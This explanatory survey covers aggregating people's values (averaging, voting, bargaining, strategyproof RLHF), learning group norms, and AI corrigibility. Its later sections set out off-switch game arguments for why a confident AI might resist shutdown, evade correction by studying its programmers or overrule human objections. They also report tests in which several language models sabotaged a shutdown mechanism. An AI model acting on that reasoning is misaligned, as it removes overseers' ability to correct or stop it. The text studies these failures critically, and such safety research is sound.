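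Platforms also attract particular kinds of people. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people check whether they are talking to an AI, recruited all its participants from one platform. It notes that they were active internet users who chose the task themselves and worked for hourly pay.

An unbalanced sample does little harm if the groups agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people judge each everyday situation in a set. All the demographic groups it recorded favoured actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. The paper still recommends larger and more varied samples, and people of the same age, gender and nationality can differ in ways that such records leave out, such as religion. The people who rate the largest commercial models may also differ from those in these research datasets.

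### Averaging everyone's scores

Suppose the agent knows exactly what everyone wants. A town of 100 people has one empty building. Sixty people score a sports hall 1 and a library 0, and the other 40 do the reverse. All 100 score a mixed centre 0.55.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes averaging people's scores for each possible future. The AI learns a model of each person and uses it to predict the score, from 0 to 1, that the person would give. For young children, it uses the models of their parents or guardians. In the town, the sports hall wins with an average of 0.60, ahead of the mixed centre at 0.55 and the library at 0.40.

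Averaging works best when people share their most important values. If nearly everyone gives a catastrophe a low score, the average will be low too, and random errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. Hibbard compares limiting each score to between 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", since nobody can add more than 1 to the total. But someone who would lose her home and someone who would be slightly annoyed can both use the full range, so the scores don't show how much each person has at stake. Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's scores, but argues that an AI that couldn't combine them would make one person a dictator.

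Averaging can also leave a minority with nothing, as it does in the town. One alternative, based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The mixed centre then wins easily. But one person who would be miserable under every option could stop the AI from helping anyone else, because nothing it did would raise the lowest score.

Hibbard compromises by applying a function f to each score before averaging, so that raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. With f(u) = log₂(1 + u), for example, the mixed centre averages 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the sports hall. A more sharply curved f gives minorities more protection, so the designer's choice of f is a moral decision too.

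The average also has to cover a fixed set of people. Hibbard uses those alive when the AI makes its calculation, so the AI gains nothing by planning to create people who are easier to please, such as 1,000 Gertrudes. People who die must stay in the average too. If nine people score a future at 0.8 and one scores it at 0.1, the average is 0.73. An AI that dropped dead people from the average could raise it to 0.8 by letting the unhappy person die. Hibbard therefore counts a dead person's score as 0, which would lower the average to 0.72.

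The set of people whose answers count can't stay fixed, because people born later deserve a say. Hibbard suggests that current members decide by consensus who else counts as human. This gives them power over newcomers, and an AI that could influence the consensus might regain control over who counts.

### Keeping separate values for separate groups

An AI doesn't always need a single set of values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, divide people into groups and learn a separate policy for each. Their method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. All groups therefore share the same scores for how well an action serves each value, while each group g has its own weights, which add up to 1:

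R_g(s, a) = w_g1 × (score for value 1) + w_g2 × (score for value 2) + ⋯

The agent shows people pairs of event sequences and asks which of the two they prefer overall and which serves each value better. The method then alternates between putting each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's answers and adjusting the scores and weights to fit the answers better. It favours groupings that predict people's choices well and whose groups clearly differ.

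Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two small worlds, with ten runs in each.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Values | following professional practice; saving lives at all costs | arriving; safety; comfort |
| Simulated people | 15, with 5 sets of weights | 28, with 14 sets of weights |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Comparisons predicted correctly | 97% | 91% |
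| Best rival method | 92% | 89% |

The 97% is an average, so the predictions could be much worse for one person. If they were perfect for fourteen people and wrong 48% of the time for a fifteenth, the average would be about the same. Some groups were also very alike. In the firefighter world, the two most similar groups typically disagreed on only 5% of comparisons, and sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same behaviour.

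Dividing people into groups works for decisions that the AI can make separately for each person, such as what to cook or which route to drive. It also lets a designer see where people disagree, which a single average hides. But the town has only one building, and knowing there is a group of 60 and a group of 40 doesn't settle what to do with it. The method also struggles if people mean different things by a value. Even when simulated people agreed on what comfort means, the learned scores for comfort matched their judgements only 75% of the time.

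*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a single policy that reflects each group in proportion to its size, without needing to know who belongs to which group. An assistant that answers thousands of similar questions could answer some of them in each group's preferred way. For a single building, the same approach would mean a lottery with a 60% chance of a sports hall and a 40% chance of a library. The lottery gives the minority a fair chance but rules out the mixed centre.

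### Votes and bargains

Voting rules need only rankings, which avoids the problem of comparing different people's scores. The simplest rule counts first choices, and the sports hall wins by 60 votes to 40. A Borda count also uses lower rankings. With three options, each person gives 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and 0 to a third. The sports hall gets 120 points, the mixed centre 100 and the library 80.

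Many developers already use something close to a Borda count, perhaps without meaning to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that this happens when they fit one reward model to the choices of people with different values. An option then scores well if it wins many comparisons against other options, however strongly people who prefer the alternatives object.

A bargaining rule starts from what would happen if people failed to agree. The economist John Nash proposed multiplying everyone's gains over that fallback and choosing the option with the largest product. Suppose the building would otherwise stay empty, and everyone scores that at 0. The sports hall and the library each give some people nothing, so their products are 0 and the mixed centre has the largest product. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the choice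 wouldn't change, and nobody has to compare one person's points with another's.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the building were already a sports hall and would stay one without an agreement, 60 people would lose from any change, and the minority would have nothing to bargain with. By setting the fallback, the designer, or whoever holds power now, effectively decides how strong each side is.

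### People who exaggerate

People who know the rule may change their answers to get a better result. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend assistance games to several humans, each of whom wants the robot to serve her own values. If the robot copies the average of what people show it, each person's best move is to show:

N × (what she wants) − (the total of what everyone else shows)

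Suppose three people share a thermostat that averages their settings. Two choose 20 degrees and the third wants 23. To get 23, she should choose 3 × 23 − 40 = 29. If the highest possible setting is 30, the other two can respond by choosing 15 while she chooses 30. The average is then 20, but the robot has false information about what all three want.

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the pranksters' messages were and partly to how many they sent.

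In the town, false answers can defeat most of the rules. If 12 of the people who want a library give the mixed centre a score of 1, it overtakes the sports hall on a simple average.

| Rule | Result if everyone is honest | How false answers can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | sports hall | 12 library supporters score the mixed centre at 1, and it wins |
| Average of log₂(1 + score) | mixed centre | 6 sports supporters score the mixed centre at 0, and the sports hall wins |
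| Highest lowest score | mixed centre | 1 person scores the mixed centre at 0, and all three options tie |
| Borda count | sports hall | 21 library supporters rank the mixed centre first, and it wins |
| Product of gains | mixed centre | 1 person scores the mixed centre at 0, and all three options tie |
| Favourite of a person chosen at random | 60% sports hall, 40% library | nobody gains by lying |

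Under a *strategyproof* rule, nobody can gain by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the last rule in the table, random dictatorship, as its main example. Under it, you have no reason to name anything but your favourite, because your answer matters only if the rule picks you.

This honesty can lead to much worse decisions. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Choosing a random person's favourite gives an average score of 0.01. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average, where k is the number of people giving feedback. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which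 implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one person or consider only two options.

Ignoring dishonest answers can be just as bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single dishonest person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, that person exaggerates about a feature nobody actually cares about.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest penalizing lies by making people live with the choices they show the robot. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two votes go to her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice makes it win and gives her 0.4. If she also gets the option she votes for as a separate reward, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33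 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This extra reward reduces the share of possible values for which lying is worthwhile from a third to a ninth.

This is a better fit for a robot that watches people do their own work than for one that sends them questionnaires, because a false answer on a questionnaire usually doesn't directly affect the person who gives it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the average with a median. Their method estimates how much each person cares about each feature of the outcome, then takes the median for each feature. On the thermostat, the median of 20, 20 and 29 is 20, so the third person gains nothing by exaggerating. People can still sometimes gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person answers more questions. The result also approaches the best possible average as the numbers of people and answers grow, but adding people helps only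 if each person answers many more questions.

The guarantee requires that the AI can adjust each feature of the outcome independently, so it does not cover many real trade-offs. It also assumes that the people who answer represent everyone the AI serves. In the survey where supporters of view A rarely replied, the median respondent held view B, although most people held view A and nobody lied.

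## Is asking about a group's norms different from asking about preferences?

All the rules for combining answers start from what each person wants. But a group also has norms, and a robot could break them even if it knew every member's preferences exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think everyone ought to. Without those beliefs, they would not want to conform. Brushing your teeth is a habit rather than a social norm, because you would do it whatever other people did.

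A norm can therefore last even if few members like it, since each person may obey only because she expects the others to disapprove if she doesn't. According to the encyclopedia, many norms are inefficient or widely unpopular, and people's behaviour often depends on what they think others expect, not on what they think is right.

### When the two questions get different answers

An agent can ask "What do you want?" or "What do people here expect?" In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked 500 young married men in Riyadh both kinds of question, in groups from the same neighbourhood. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the true share.

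The Riyadh men's guesses weren't far off. Supporters guessed about 7 points too low on average and opponents 11, so the typical guess was still a clear majority. On climate change, asking people what they would do and asking what they think others would do produce opposite answers. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* reports that most people in 114 of 125 countries would accept a personal cost to fight climate change, but in 110 countries most people think that less than half of their fellow citizens would. Our World in Data reports that, on average in the same survey, 69% of people would give 1% of their income, while people guess that 43% of others would.

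An agent can't correct people's guesses about what others think by adding a fixed amount. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that Brazilians underestimated the share of people who think climate change is mainly human-caused by 12 percentage points, while people in China overestimated it by 17.

A mistaken belief about what others think can affect what people do. Bursztyn and colleagues told half of the Riyadh men how many in their group had agreed. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, about 16% of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6%, although the study was too small to detect a change in employment. An agent that asked only about preferences would not have known why so few wives worked, while asking only about expectations would have taught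 it a norm that weakened once people heard each other's private answers.

### Penalties or constraints

A designer can add the group's norm to the hidden state, alongside the value parameter θ. The agent then needs a way to act on it. One way is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each violation:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (1 if the action breaks the norm, otherwise 0)

An agent that is unsure whether the norm exists multiplies λ by the probability that it does.

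The other way is to leave the reward alone and restrict the agent's choice of policy π:

maximise the expected reward of π, subject to π satisfying the norm

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein argue for constraints in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* because small changes to a reward function can have large, unpredictable effects on behaviour. Their constraints can forbid certain states or limit the expected total of violations.

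Suppose a robot makes ten identical trips and gains 3 points each time it takes a shortcut across a lawn. The neighbours tolerate only one crossing. If each crossing carries a penalty below 3 points, the robot crosses ten times. If the penalty is above 3, it never crosses, and at exactly 3 it has no reason to prefer any number of crossings. A constraint of at most one crossing makes it cross once.

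Svegliato and colleagues saw much the same pattern when seven planning and robotics experts programmed a simulated self-driving car. The car was allowed to break a speed rule at most once on average. When the experts wrote this limit as a constraint, every car used its one violation and was otherwise as fast as possible. When they edited the reward instead, most cars either broke the rule too often or drove more slowly than they had to. Editing the reward also took longer, 45 minutes on average compared with 24. The task suited constraints because the requirement was itself a limit on the number of violations.

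Constraints do worse than penalties when the robot should break a norm. If the robot has to cross the lawn to deliver medicine worth 100 points, a penalty of 20 lets it cross, while an absolute ban leaves the patient without medicine. But if the penalty stands for the group's actual sanctions and the neighbours notice only half of the crossings, the expected penalty halves, and the robot has a reason to cross when nobody is looking.

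### Inferring norms from what others do

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn norms without asking anyone. Each agent has its own reward and assumes that the others pursue theirs while following shared norms they already know. It uses the Boltzmann model to predict how the others would act if a given norm existed, and updates its belief in that norm by Bayes' rule.

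For example, suppose a hungry player would take apples from someone else's territory 80% of the time if no norm forbade it, and 5% of the time if one did. Seeing the player walk past the apples multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.95 ÷ 0.2, or 4.75, while seeing the player take them divides the odds by 16. A player who doesn't want apples would walk past either way, so the agent learns nothing about the norm from watching that player.

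In theory, the agent should weigh each possible violation by the probability that the norm exists. This is hard when there are many possible sets of norms, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, the agent obeys every norm whose probability is above a fixed threshold. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for a few steps, then draws again. Thresholding can make the agent reckless about norms just below the threshold. If the threshold is 95%, an agent that is 90% sure of a norm will break it to gain one point, even if the penalty is 20 points.

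The learner was tested in a simulated world with apple orchards, a river that needs cleaning, private territories and different roles. Three experienced players followed five norms, and the learner considered 68 candidates. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the norms in force, on average, while methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it was at least 95% sure of were real. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. It had never seen anyone move under those conditions, because the experienced players cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

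The learner also missed a real norm, that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them, and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the norm and ended up only 40% sure that it existed.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, also learn from compliance, since a group that rarely breaks its rules gives few penalties to learn from. Their method infers a person's goal, lists the other ways to reach it, and looks for steps that people always avoid. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although they could, there may be a norm against it. The basic version assumes that nobody breaks norms, so a single traveller who changed planes there would rule this one out. An extended version allows for violations.

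### Asking how to balance several norms

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines watching people with asking them questions. The agent first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward function from each demonstrator. To learn how much weight to give each function, it shows a person two examples of its own behaviour and asks which is better, choosing pairs for which either answer would rule out many possible weights. It uses Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over the weights, then trains with the average weights.

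In the first test, an agent had 75 steps on a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. Its programmed task rewarded only time spent at the extinguisher. It learned to help people from 50 demonstrations, and a program that put saving people first answered its 25 comparison questions. The agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps fighting the fire. An agent trained by RLHF on 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The RLHF agent had neither the demonstrations nor the programmed reward, so better questions alone don't explain the difference.

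The second test has packages to deliver, people to help, tiles to clean and vases that break if the agent steps on them. One demonstrator helps people and the other cleans, but both avoid the vases. With 25 comparisons, the agent usually came close to the balance of delivering, helping and cleaning that the simulated respondent wanted. It broke more vases as it gave more weight to deliveries, because the delivery reward ignored vases. A goal with enough weight can therefore outweigh a norm that is part of the reward.

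Peschl and colleagues also removed the delivery reward and had the respondent always favour the example with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because it could only combine the two demonstrators' rewards using positive weights, and both rewards favoured keeping the vases whole. This restriction protects a norm from a malicious respondent only if all the demonstrators follow the norm.

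Random answers to one question in ten made the agent's balance noticeably less accurate, and no real people took part. The questions are also about preferences. The norms come from the demonstrations, and a single respondent decides how to trade them off, whatever the rest of the group expects.

### Can current models work out an unfamiliar norm?

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on norms they couldn't have learned in training. A newcomer enters a simulated café with several other agents and has to reach two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The café has one of 50 arbitrary norms. Some concern where agents may go ("leave only by the left door"), and others concern when they may move, how they queue, or who gets which seat. Agents can always break the norm, but a red X immediately marks any that do.

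The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it can revise its written statement of what the norm is. It then uses its final statement in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. A trial succeeds only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking it.

| | Success in the same café | Success in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
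| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

The human figure counts only the best attempt at each norm, so it shows that people can solve the task but overstates how well a typical person does. The models struggled mainly with finding the norm. Claude Opus 5 completed 96% of its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. The newcomer can't ask questions in NormGym, but this increase gives a rough idea of how much one perfect answer would help.

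The stronger models' statements improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and seeing penalties. They improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching compliant behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that agents must not move near members of another group. It kept this rule after observing others make 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after receiving a penalty itself.

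Models also invented rules. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% were unrelated to the real norm, much like the false norms that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner learned. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success rate on new norms from zero to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

### Asking, watching and being sanctioned

NormGym's scoring shows how many points the newcomer can avoid losing by choosing the right source of evidence. Each step subtracts 0.1 points and each violation subtracts 20. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the norm forbids the direct route, and that the detour adds 20 steps, which subtract 2 points.

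- **Asking:** a reliable answer saves the detour half the time, so it is worth 1 point.
- **Watching:** if another agent takes the direct route, the presence or absence of a red X settles the matter. This is also worth 1 point, so the newcomer should wait if it expects to see someone cross within ten steps.
- **Being sanctioned:** trying the direct route loses 10 points on average, 8 more than the detour. Knowing the answer then saves 1 point per later trip, so the experiment pays off only after eight more trips.

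The models therefore learned best from the most expensive source. Outside a simulation, a violation can also hurt or offend someone.

Asking and observing can both mislead. A respondent can report only what she believes the group expects, and the Saudi and climate surveys show how wrong that belief can be. An observer can mistake a habit for a rule. When Li and colleagues gave all the other agents a harmless shared habit, GPT-5.6 Sol still solved six of eight norms perfectly but did worse on the other two. A sanction is better evidence that a rule exists, but it doesn't reveal which feature of the action broke the rule. NormGym's sanctions are also always immediate, public and correct, but real ones may not be.

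An agent could first watch the group to build a short list of possible norms, then ask about the ones that would change its plans. None of these experiments lets an agent watch, ask and receive sanctions, so it is still unknown how well this would work.

### How obeying a norm can keep it going

Norms and values also change each other. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) use "value-norm equilibrium" for a state in which a group's norms match what its members value. They propose tipping points in both directions. If values shift far enough, people stop obeying an old norm or the group revises it. If a norm succeeds for long enough, people may come to value what it requires. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and they note that nobody has measured where these tipping points lie. High compliance doesn't show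 that a group is in equilibrium, because people may obey out of fear rather than conviction.

When an agent obeys a norm, others can take its behaviour as evidence that the norm exists. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes towards tattooed teachers, notes that public behaviour can sustain a perceived norm after people's private views have changed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan produced a similar effect in a simulation of three learners with no established norms. Each learner tried out possible rules and took the others' behaviour as evidence, until all three were convinced that they shared certain norms, many of which served no purpose.

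An assistant in Riyadh might notice that few wives work, infer that the neighbours disapprove, and stop mentioning job advertisements. Its silence would help to confirm that impression, even though most of the men didn't disapprove. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest letting members of a group test a norm by breaking it in low-risk ways and explaining why. The assistant could also obey the norm for now and tell people what their neighbours had said in private, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. But telling people this changed how they behaved, so an agent that reports a group's views also influences its norms.

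## Does the agent stay open to correction once it is confident?

An agent can get a person's values or a group's norms wrong, and people will then want to stop or change it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a standard definition of a *corrigible* system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Most goals give a system a reason to resist, because it can't achieve them once someone has switched it off. An agent that is unsure about θ has a reason to accept correction, since an attempt to stop it is evidence that it has misjudged what people want. That reason gets weaker as the agent becomes more confident.

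### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a robot three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is:

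Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

A human who never makes mistakes allows the action only when its value to her, U, is positive. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is Good's argument about free information again, because the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive. If lightning determined whether the robot was switched off, the robot would gain nothing by waiting, because lightning doesn't depend on U.

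Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) on average, and waiting for the human to decide is worth 10(p − e). If p is above one half, waiting is better only when e is below 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence p | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
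|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

With these stakes, the robot defers only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Even if she never errs, a robot that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 by waiting, so it will act alone if the penalty for interrupting her is greater than 0.5.

The more a bad action could lose, the more human error the robot will accept and still wait for the human's decision. If a bad action loses 1,000, a robot that is 99.9% sure the action is good will still wait for a human who errs up to 9% of the time. If the loss is only 10, that limit drops to 0.1%. But the higher limit applies only if the robot's model includes the possible loss of 1,000.

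Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Such a robot is easier to correct but less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

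### Longer games

The original game lasts one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to many rounds and several possible actions, and lets the robot decide whether to obey an instruction to shut down. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, and the human tells the robot to shut down after it proposes one of them. The robot learns that this action is bad but nothing about the other one. If the other action is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points a round, and the human judges it correctly, staying on to propose it is worth 495 points on average. Shutting down is worth 0, so the robot disobeys.

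Letting the human also reply "wait" solves this problem. If she tells the robot to shut down when she could have told it to wait, the robot can infer that none of its actions is worth taking.

Human error is harder to deal with in longer games, because a long plan is harder to judge than a single act. A household robot can't avoid this by asking about one small act at a time, because it would be useless if it asked before picking up every mug. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that its disobedient robots mostly pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. It suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

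### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI thinks that the right objective is A, B or C. It has started to pursue A when its programmers reach for the off switch, so it rules out A and gives B and C even odds. If it picks one of them, it scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 50. If it allows the shutdown, the programmers will pursue the right objective themselves, less skilfully, and score 60. If these are its only options, the AI should allow the shutdown. But it could also avoid the shutdown, study the programmers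 until it knows which objective is right, and then score 100. It will prefer this plan if studying them lowers its score by less than 40 points.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI believe it will never learn the right objective. The AI was willing to shut down only because it believed the programmers' behaviour would follow that objective, and in that case it can learn the objective by watching them. If the AI has doubts that no evidence could resolve, it maximises the average reward under its belief. Arbital argues that a capable AI would foresee all this and resist from the start. It would also resist changes to its learning rule, because a different rule could lead it to an objective that scores badly under the present one.

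Whether this resistance harms people depends on the AI's model. If the right objective is among the AI's candidates and it interprets people correctly, people get 100 instead of 60. If the model is wrong, the AI scores 100 on an objective nobody holds, and people can no longer stop it.

A confident agent can also dismiss a correction as a mistake. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure an action is good and assumes its owner presses the switch by mistake one time in ten. One press divides the odds by nine, leaving the robot 99.1% sure. Even if the robot treated every press as independent evidence, she would have to press the switch four times before it thought the action was probably bad.

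### When the reward function contains a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to accept correction. A human advises a robot that can take a safe action, worth 1, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises, even though it is still uncertain about θ.

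In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while the other 95% of cases earn at most 2 each. She would be better off without the robot. Carey then tries several remedies:

| What the designer adds | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|
| An off switch that the robot may ignore | below 0 |
| A hard-coded rule to shut down when told | above 0 (one simple way of advising the robot earns 0.9) |
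| The same rule, but the robot can avoid situations where the switch works | below 0 |
| The rule plus a large reward for shutting down | 0, because working robots shut down too |
| The rule plus compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty | above 0 |
| The rule plus compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the switch brings a small gain | below 0 |

The theorems about the off-switch game don't cover these cases, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about its reward are correct. But people mainly need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that designers can verify on its own. It should override the rest of the system, and the robot should have no reason to remove it. The examples use invented numbers, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

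Testing the robot's model before trusting it doesn't always help. Suppose a robot obeys at first and acts independently only if its model has predicted the human's choices well. If it records a good action and a bad one under the same name because it can't tell them apart, its predictions will look perfect. Once it acts independently, it may choose the bad action every time.

### Replies to the objection

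Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argues that the AI could become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. He says an AI that starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it gradually will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. People can also veto further observation, and the AI has a reason to let them unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

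Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. By then, he thinks, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would have led it far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

A wide range of possible values doesn't rule that out. The robot with the modest owner had its owner's true values among its candidates and still became sure of the opposite, because its answer model was wrong. Designers could also include many answer models, but the robot may then have doubts that no answer can resolve, and those doubts give it no reason to defer.

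Another reply is to have the AI assume that people's values keep changing, so that it never finishes learning them. This limits the AI's confidence but may not keep it deferring to people. For example, the earlier assistant assumed a 5% chance that its user's taste would change between answers, and that her answers were right 80% of the time. Before each new answer, it is at most about 93% sure of her taste. With the stakes in the off-switch example, it would let her decide only if she made mistakes less than about 7% of the time, but it assumes 20%. It would therefore overrule a single objection, though two in a row would change its mind.

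Another reply is to accept that a well-informed agent should sometimes act alone, as the car with the toddler does. Russell argues that if the AI's final objective gave people 99.9% of the benefit of the true one, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct. But if the designers had left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them put it back. This reply therefore depends on people being able to check the AI's values before they give up control, but the alignment tests described earlier required testers to know their own reward functions exactly.

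### Incomplete preferences and a shutdown rule that comes first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns from a set of human choices before deciding whether to defer to the human. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers if the human sometimes makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's values never deferred, while robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did.

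A robot can mistake a person's indecision for error. Suppose a woman compares flats by rent and by distance from work but has no fixed way to trade one against the other. If a survey forces her to choose, she may pick the cheap flat today and the nearby one tomorrow. The robot treats the reversal as an error, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her say that she can't compare the two flats, which means she has *incomplete preferences*, and have the robot learn several utility functions for her.

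They prove that if the human makes no mistakes, no other option is then better than deferring. This doesn't make deferring the best option, because the robot may be unable to compare deferring with acting and so remain undecided.

For shutdown, the proposal no longer relies on the robot's uncertainty about values. A robot that earns 10 points per task would give up a 100-point bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction if disobeying let it complete 11 more tasks. An infinite bonus would make every task worth the same by comparison, so the robot couldn't choose between ways of doing its job. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank obedience above the task. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, because no number of task gains can outweigh obedience.

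They prove that, under this ranking, the robot never blocks a shutdown people have ordered, never causes one they haven't ordered, and otherwise still chooses the best way to do its task. Becoming more confident about θ doesn't weaken its obedience. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi also ranks separate objectives, including deference and a limited task reward, and proves corrigibility in an off-switch game where the players don't see everything.

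The proof by Benavoli and colleagues concerns preferences that the robot already has, and the paper leaves open how to build those preferences into a real system. The proof also doesn't cover a robot that accepts a loss now to influence whether anyone gives the instruction later, situations with several people or AIs, or a human and a robot with different beliefs about the world. Absolute priorities also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since any journey could cause a death. Shutdown is a clearer instruction, but it is safe only if someone or something else can take over, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

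Telling a model which instructions take priority isn't enough to keep it open to correction. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message.

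### Correcting a robot with a single action

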